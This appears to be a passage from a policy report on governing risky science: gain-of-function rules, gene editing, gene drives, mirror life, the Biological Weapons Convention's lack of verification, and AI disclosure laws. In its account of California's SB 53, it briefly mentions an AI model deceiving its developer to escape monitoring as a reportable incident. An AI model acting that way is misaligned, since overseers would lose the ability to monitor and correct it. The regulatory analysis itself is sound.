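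Scientists disagree about the policy's likely effects. Lipsitch told *Science* that it could prove too permissive or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to chill all research on infectious disease, and she notes that researchers often run an experiment because they cannot predict the result. The suspensions under the 2025 order lend her some support. NIH halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson calls the policy excellent and doubts that dangerous gain-of-function work has ever helped produce a drug or vaccine.

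Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review body are in place. A ban on privately funded work would need an act of Congress. On 17 November the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for such work as something an interagency group would explore. Universities with federal grants must report their privately funded gain-of-function research, but companies without federal money have no such duty.

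### He Jiankui and the WHO registry

In 2015 scientists at an international summit in Washington agreed that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. Such edits are heritable, so mistakes could pass to later generations. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to stop the girls' HIV-positive father from infecting them.

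Most of the usual checks failed. The trial had forged ethics papers, and He Jiankui entered it in a Chinese clinical-trial registry only weeks before the news broke, after the children had been conceived. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some objected, but none made the plans public. A 2017 report from the American national academies had listed conditions under which such a trial might be acceptable, and he claimed to have met them.

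His university dismissed him, no journal published his paper, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo.

WHO convened an expert committee, opened a registry of human genome-editing trials in 2019 and published a governance framework in 2021. The committee's recommendations included a confidential way to report suspected illegal or unethical work, which the scientists who knew of He's plans had lacked. But WHO cannot force anyone to register. The registry draws on existing lists of clinical trials, so it would not have exposed He any sooner than his own late entry did.

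In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Metzl describes a world in which some countries have tough standards for genome editing, some have weak ones and some have none. Metzl wants registries so that researchers cannot do high-impact work "in the shadows". Private funding makes such secrecy harder to prevent. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe. Unlike He Jiankui, it published its plans, but it does not need a public funder's approval to carry them out.

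### Esvelt on gene drives and pandemic viruses

Most genes pass to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it and it spreads through wild populations. In 2014 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues proposed building gene drives with CRISPR and called for public discussion before anyone built one. Two biologists in San Diego published a working version in fruit flies within a year.

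Esvelt, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that researchers should disclose gene-drive experiments before they begin, because a drive that is released or escapes from a laboratory could change an environment shared by people who never agreed to it. If scientists work in private, the public learns of a project only after much of the money and effort has been spent. But a scientist who publishes a plan alone may be overtaken by a rival, so Esvelt wants funders, journals and patent holders to require openness from everyone at once. He practiced this openness himself in 2016, when he asked residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard about releasing mice engineered to resist Lyme disease and promised to drop the idea if they refused. No general rule requires other gene-drive researchers to publish their plans.

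Esvelt's advice on viruses is nearly the reverse. He thinks scientists should not try to identify which animal viruses could start a pandemic, and should not publish the answer if they find it, because many trained people can now make a virus from its published sequence and would learn which ones to choose. Advocates of virus hunting say that early identification would speed up vaccines. Esvelt answers that the gain is small because nobody can test whether a vaccine protects people until an outbreak begins. In 2021 the United States Agency for International Development started a $125 million programme to find such viruses. It closed the programme in 2023 after objections from Esvelt and others, including White House officials.

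He can hold both views because gene drives are easier to defend against than pandemic viruses. A gene drive spreads over many generations, biologists can detect it by sequencing, and they could in principle release a second drive to overwrite it, so a would-be attacker gains little from a published plan. A pandemic virus can cross the world in weeks, while vaccines take months at best.

His second rule is harder to apply because somebody has to decide which questions are too dangerous to ask, and cannot fully explain the decision without revealing part of the answer. Outsiders would have to trust that judgement, even when it suited the people making it.

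### The warning against mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Life uses only one form of most of them, left-handed for the building blocks of proteins and right-handed for the sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems identify molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to recognise it, and so might many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

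In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report in support. Several of them had once regarded mirror life as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group thought mirror life was at least a decade away. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs.

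The warning has won wide support. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on the danger. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But no government has banned the work by law, and some scientists think a ban would be premature, Huxiu reports. It is also hard to decide which work to restrict, because some components that would help drug makers would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

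The agreement is largely untested because no one can build a mirror bacterium yet, so nobody has had to give up much. The timing is good by Collingridge's standard, since no company or laboratory depends on mirror organisms. But the evidence of harm is theoretical, and a company that came close to building one could exploit that uncertainty.

### Why some requests succeeded

Scientists complied most readily when a request was narrow and temporary and came from people they knew. The 1974 letter and the 2012 flu pause both met these conditions, and the scientists involved expected to resume their work. The people behind these pauses were among those with the most to lose from them, so their colleagues had little reason to suspect them of trying to hold back rivals.

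Timing also mattered. Berg and the mirror-life group asked scientists not to start work, while the biosecurity board asked two teams to suppress finished work. He Jiankui's case was different because he stood to become famous by going first and needed only a handful of collaborators and a few willing couples. When one person can do the harm, near-universal compliance is not enough, and the state's power to prosecute becomes much more important.

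Secret breaches would also distort this comparison. Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 or 2012, so the main evidence that scientists kept to the pauses is that no one has reported a breach.

### Who should decide?

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause on recombinant DNA research. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Their guidelines also helped to keep legislators out, and Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. Critics of the flu experiments similarly complain that the people who judged the risks had careers that depended on the work.

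Defenders of self-regulation reply that outsiders lack the expertise to tell a dangerous experiment from a harmless one, and that governments are slow. Recent American experience partly supports them. The 2025 order took more than fourteen months to produce a policy, and meanwhile it stopped work on tuberculosis and antibodies. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter did not need a government process, and their pause began as soon as colleagues read it.

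Scientists' expertise is a good reason for them to act first and to advise, but not for them to decide alone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and handed the question to a citizens' board that included a nurse and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with safeguards beyond those NIH required, and the city made these safeguards law in 1977. The board's members had learned enough to reach a decision that both universities could work under. Fifty years later, the new American policy encourages but does not require universities to put local residents on the committees that review dangerous research.

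## What came of banning biological weapons without inspections?

Colleagues and grant committees have little influence over scientists whom a government has ordered to make weapons in secret. The main restraint on governments is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 190 member states after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Egypt and Israel are among the few countries that are not members.

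None of the treaty's 15 articles provides for inspectors. The omission suited both superpowers. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for germs that act slowly and unpredictably. The United States therefore gave up nothing by signing. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. In August 1971 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

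### A ban on purposes

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They also may not have weapons designed to deliver such agents. Lawyers call this ban based on purpose a general-purpose criterion. Quantity can be evidence of purpose, since testing a vaccine may take a little anthrax but never tonnes.

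This wording covers even agents that nobody had imagined in 1972. In August 2026 the chair of the treaty's working group mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The treaty already forbids making such a virus for use as a weapon.

Outsiders have to judge intentions, which is hard because defensive research can look much like weapons research. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment. American officials said they were studying threats in order to defend against them. Some arms-control lawyers thought the bomblet was illegal whatever the motive, because the treaty's clause on delivery devices makes no exception for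 defence, but no body existed that could settle the question.

### Taking a complaint to the Security Council

A member that suspects another of cheating can call a meeting of all members. This has happened twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members could not agree on what had happened. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and that meeting also ended without agreement.

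Article VI offers a stronger remedy by letting a member complain to the UN Security Council, and every member must cooperate with any investigation the council starts. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, including one into their own conduct. No state used the article until October 2022, when Russia alleged biological weapons activity in Ukraine. UN disarmament officials told the council that they knew of no such programme. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry, while three council members voted against it and ten abstained.

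The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack without the Security Council's approval. But this power covers only the use of a weapon, so it can't be used to look for a hidden stockpile or factory.

### How the chemical ban differs

Like the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and an organisation to check on them, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, puts the convention's membership at 193 states. The OPCW has about 500 staff, while the BWC has a support unit of four people in Geneva who collect documents and organise meetings.

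Members of the chemical treaty must declare their weapons, their old weapons factories, and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find on site. By July 2023 they had confirmed that the eight states with declared stockpiles had destroyed their entire stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in total. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

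| | Biological Weapons Convention | Draft biological protocol, 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yearly, no legal penalty for silence | Legally binding | Legally binding |
| Routine visits | None | Randomly chosen declared sites | Declared military and industrial sites |
| Suspected breach | Members' meeting or Security Council | Investigation by a new organisation | Challenge inspection |
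| Permanent staff | Four | New inspectorate | About 500 |

Inspection has not stopped all cheating, and the OPCW has been much better at checking what states declare than at finding what they conceal. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for several chemical attacks. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said the country might have more than a hundred sites linked to chemical weapons, several times the number it had declared. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because an accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

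Chemical weapons are also easier to account for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them, but a laboratory can regrow a microbe from a tiny sample, so destroying a stock of germs is weaker evidence that a country has disarmed.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing the ban. Within two years it had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that produced vaccines and medicines as a cover for weapons work. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

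The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in April 1979 could have exposed the Soviet weapons program. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly questioned this account in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, but the treaty's members could do little more than ask for an explanation. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to defend the meat story, and some American scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

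Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the secret police. The samples showed that victims had breathed in the bacteria. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat would have caused illness wherever people ate it, so this pattern was strong evidence against the bad-meat explanation, which Meselson had once accepted.

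By then a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had revealed the wider programme. He had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad before fleeing to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts obstructed them and denied making weapons, but the experts left convinced they had seen an offensive programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it existed and ordered it to end. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States the same year and described its scale.

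Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s after disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has stated in its yearly compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The published reports contain too little evidence for readers to judge the claim, and no inspector has a right to enter the laboratories.

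### What governments declare

The treaty's members created the yearly confidence-building measures in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They added forms in 1991 and made only small changes in 2011. States are supposed to file by 15 April for the previous calendar year. The forms cover the location, size, funding and type of work of laboratories that work with the most dangerous microbes. They also cover biological defence work, including work by contractors, and past weapons work back to 1946.

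Filing has become more common. States submitted 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, a record at the time, according to CBW Events. Shearer and colleagues found that no more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. In the latest detailed count, Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told a Geneva meeting that 102 returns had arrived by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier (United Nations, transcript of *Measures on confidence-building and transparency*, 2025). The number of members that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

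Only 35% of the 2025 returns were open to the public, or about 36. That is fewer than one member in five.

Governments do not read one another's returns much either. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled about 60 national officials who handle treaty business. Of those who answered, 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, and 7% did so regularly. The sample was small, and officials who attend such workshops are probably more interested in the treaty than most, so actual readership could be lower. Members do not currently discuss the returns together, but 77% saw value in doing so.

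Many states that fail to file lack the means. Feakes said that some officials have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries, while others have too few staff or too little time. Several delegates supported making the returns compulsory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Bhutan argued that small states lacked resources, not political will. Longer forms would make returns more informative but might lead fewer states to file.

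More filing would not solve the main problem, which is that a government can leave out whatever it wants to hide. The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 that omitted its weapons programme. Russia acknowledged past offensive work in its 1992 return, after Yeltsin had admitted it. The United States did not declare the bomblet tests that the *New York Times* revealed. Feakes himself said that the measures were not designed for assessing compliance. They are more useful between states that already have little to hide, since a published account of a new laboratory can prevent unfounded suspicion.

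### VEREX and the draft protocol

The members first examined verification seriously in 1992 and 1993, through a group of government experts known as VEREX. The experts studied 21 measures, including satellite monitoring, reviews of scientific publications, visits, sampling and permanent instruments on site. They considered what information each would provide, how well it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and how much it would endanger commercial secrets. They concluded that no measure would be enough alone. They thought combinations, such as declarations followed by visits, could increase confidence that states were complying, but did not claim that any combination could prove it.

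That study led the members to open talks in 1995 on a legally binding protocol. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare defence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other facilities. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of them, asked states to clarify unclear declarations, and investigated suspected breaches.

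On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His government thought visits to declared sites would not catch a state that hid its weapons work elsewhere. It also feared that declarations and visits would reveal weaknesses in American defences to adversaries, and that foreign inspectors could steal trade secrets from the American biotechnology industry, the world's largest. Mahley also said the protocol would endanger the export controls that Western states use to keep sensitive equipment from suspected weapons programmes.

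Supporters of the protocol had answers to most of these objections. Under its rules for visits, the host could cover equipment, put papers away and limit what inspectors saw. OPCW inspectors were already visiting American chemical plants under similar protections. The United States also described its defence programme in its yearly returns, so some of the information was already public. Several governments also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits that the United States now called too weak to work.

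The trade-secret objection is stronger in biology than in chemistry, because much of a biological product's value may lie in a single strain of microbe, and an inspector who obtained a sample could have the whole secret. That risk would justify strict limits on sampling, but it is a weaker reason to refuse visits without sampling.

The objection about hidden sites is the most serious, and Iraq's experience partly supports it. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, yet they needed four years to establish that it had made biological weapons. Trade records helped most, by showing that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making germ agents, and after a senior official defected in August it also admitted putting them into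 bombs and missile warheads. Inspectors can therefore uncover a biological programme, but those in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol offered.

Random visits would have had a more modest purpose. If the protocol had required a state to declare a plant, hiding the plant would itself have been a breach, which an intelligence report or a defector could have exposed. The state would also have had to keep its weapons work out of any site inspectors might visit. That would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, which ran much of its programme in apparently civilian institutes.

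The other members could have continued without the United States, and some wanted to, but the talks worked by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) blames that rule for halting them. At a review conference in December 2001, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. Verification then stayed off the formal agenda until 2022.

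### The Working Group, 2022 to 2026

A review conference in December 2022 set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including verification, declarations and national laws, and was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Its recommendations go to the next review conference, due in 2027.

The group missed the 2025 target. When its December session closed, members had formally agreed on about half of the draft report. They spent the final day mostly on who should sit on a committee overseeing aid to poorer members. In his CBW Events reports, the British analyst Richard Guthrie criticised Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported. The annual meeting of all the members followed on 15 December and lasted one day instead of three. According to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the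 states adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Russia had objected to the rules in the two previous years as well, because of the rights they give to observers. Delegations submitted 44 papers, many of them speeches they could not deliver.

The talks went better in 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) records that the share of the text agreed formally or informally rose from about 60% to 75% during the February session. By the end of August it was 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These percentages overstate the progress, since no paragraph is final until the members accept the whole report, and the chair warned in February that the remaining parts might be the hardest. States still disagreed about whether verification measures must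 be legally binding and whether each new body must decide by consensus. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also lists export controls among the contested issues.

The tenth and last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. In August the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun discussing working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so it could support investigations of attacks but not of secret programmes.

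Even a successful session would not produce an inspectorate. The draft would create a scientific advisory body, a body to organise cooperation, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification. Guthrie (2025), in *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections*, expects the new group to meet 20 days a year and its results to go to the review conference after next, with substantive negotiations to follow if all goes well. The chair expects that conference in 2032. Guthrie estimates that this first phase would cost two to three times the treaty's present budget.

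China says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification. Iran and Russia have often demanded verification too, but they have also blocked consensus in recent years. Guthrie thinks it would be odd for states that once refused other measures because verification was missing to obstruct the talks now that verification is on the agenda. They still might, since a government risks little by demanding a strict protocol as long as others are certain to refuse it.

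### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called it brilliant. But Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and the White House published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an analysis on The Trench, a specialist blog about chemical and biological weapons.

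American officials gave more detail at a side event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, suggested that AI could help states compile their yearly returns and could flag worrying research. He also mentioned using it to monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, trace who was responsible, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might "possibly" support verification measures one day, but did not mention it when he discussed verification at the end of his speech. The speakers avoided a question about how anyone would test such a system or keep it trustworthy. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) took DiNanno's presence as a sign of serious political interest, whereas The Trench saw little substance in the event.

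Analysts agree that AI could help with paperwork and searching. It could translate returns, which arrive in six languages, and compare them with scientific papers and other public records. This could be a real help because so few officials read the returns. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, adds that AI could search public information for signs of secret programmes. But AI cannot detect a purpose that has left no trace in the data, and Fluegel sees no prospect that AI alone could fill the gap in the treaty, since the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon.

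Most suspicious findings would also be false alarms, because weapons programmes are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 laboratories were doing illegal work, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag 9 guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Somebody would have to visit all 109 to tell them apart, and the treaty provides no inspectors. Real systems would probably do worse, since developers have very few confirmed weapons programmes on which to train a model.

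Trust would be another difficulty. Guthrie asks whether governments would let a shared system learn from classified information that might leak, and whether they would accept its conclusions when nobody could see how it had reached them. An accused state could blame the software or whoever built it. China and Russia would be especially likely to do so if the system were American.

Fluegel recommended treating the speech mainly as a political opening and drawing the United States into wider work on the treaty. There is little sign that this has worked. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation questioned the references to legally binding verification.

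### What the ban achieved

No government now claims to have biological weapons or a right to use them, whereas in the 1960s the United States ran an open programme with its own budget. According to CBW Events, the treaty played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.

The treaty's share of the credit is hard to measure. Germs are unreliable weapons, and states with nuclear arms have less need of them, so many governments might have forgone them without the treaty. The United States gave up its programme before the treaty existed. Governments' responses to accusations are stronger evidence for the norm. They deny the charge or claim a defensive purpose, but do not argue that such weapons are legitimate. The ban also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to confront Gorbachev after Pasechnik told them what he knew.

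But the treaty's own procedures have never exposed a secret programme. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet one, and inspectors working under ceasefire terms uncovered Iraq's. South Africa joined the treaty in 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s that developed poisons and germs for assassinations. The public learned the details only after police arrested the programme's director, Wouter Basson, in 1997 and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings in 1998.

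These are only the programmes that came to light. The lack of other discoveries is weak evidence of compliance, because nobody has had the right to inspect. A norm can discourage governments that care about their reputation or see little use for the weapons. The Soviet leaders wanted the weapons and expected to keep them secret, which they largely did for 14 years after the treaty came into force, until Pasechnik defected.

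## What must AI companies disclose, and does disclosure change what they do?

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments file yearly reports that few officials read and nobody checks. Laws that make AI companies disclose their risks could fail the same way. But a government can fine a company that does business in its territory, while it can't fine another state.

### The European Union

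The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. If a developer trains one with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

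The Act's Code of Practice sets out in detail how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send the AI Office any update within five business days, with a changelog, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). They must also send the office a report on each high-risk model before releasing it. Independent evaluators must normally assess the model too, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is no riskier than one already known to be safe. The public gets only summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce the risks.

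Under the code, a signatory has two days to file a first incident report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days after a serious security breach such as the theft of the model, ten days after a death, and fifteen days after other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act since the same date.

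### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the limit drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers a catastrophe, which an analysis by the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if someone dies or is injured, a condition the California Legislature added by amendment. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing injury, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

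Developers may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for this limit. An engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

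New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same companies as SB 53 but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and relies on existing labour law to protect whistleblowers.

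Illinois has enacted SB 315, which also combines transparency duties, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state regulation.

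### China

China regulates services, whereas the American and European rules apply to models above a certain size. Since August 2023, any company whose generative AI service is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns whether the model's answers are politically acceptable. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes the result as accountability to the state through central monitoring, filings and auditable assessments.

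The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. A separate rule, in force since November 2025, requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than the Western ones, but the rule covers attacks on the operator's own network, so it may not apply when a company's model attacks someone else.

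| | Who has the strictest duties | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| California | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York | Much the same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
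| China | Public services that could influence opinion | 1 to 4 hours for serious cyber incidents | 10 million yuan | In force |

The EU's and California's fines differ far more than their disclosure duties do. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

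Many technology companies want one national rule that overrides, or "preempts", state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

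The order cannot repeal a state law, but it can discourage new ones, as can pressure from the White House. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado rewrote its broader 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

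Congress has moved towards a compromise. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require companies to disclose work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audits.

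Democrats will control both houses from January, so a federal minimum now looks more likely than a ban on state rules. The state laws remain in force until Congress passes its own.

### Voluntary frameworks and the White House accord

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Developers also publish system cards with new models, which describe how the company tested the model and what it found. A system card should show whether the company kept the promises in its framework when developing that model.

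In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Press reports that month described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Voluntary statements can still have legal consequences. Consumer-protection law punishes companies that mislead the public, so a developer takes a legal risk if it publicly claims to follow a safety rule and does not. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

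### How disclosure could change conduct

Disclosure changes what a company does only if the company releases accurate information and that information reaches people who can judge it. Those people must be able to impose a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or a ban. The penalty, or the prospect of it, must be large enough to make the company act differently.

Restaurant hygiene is a simple case where disclosure can work. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade in the window after each inspection. An official had checked the kitchen, any customer could understand the grade, and customers could easily eat elsewhere. One study found that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell, though a later reanalysis disputed the effect on health. Frontier AI has no public inspector in most countries, no simple grade and few alternative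 suppliers.

### How much do companies reveal?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it, with one point for each disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

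The index's average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. The fall overstates the decline in openness, because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI and Midjourney. The index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so its results are a baseline for the new laws rather than a test of them.

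Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses far higher than the other nine, with about five times as many points on average on questions about data, labour and computing. A likely reason is that corporate customers, unlike users of free chatbots, can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. But these companies may also have less to hide, since most do not compete to build the most advanced models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

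A high score on the index does not mean that a model is safe. The index rewards disclosure on many subjects, including environmental effects, so a company could score well while disclosing little about the dangerous capabilities that worry regulators most.

### Revisions that readers cannot see

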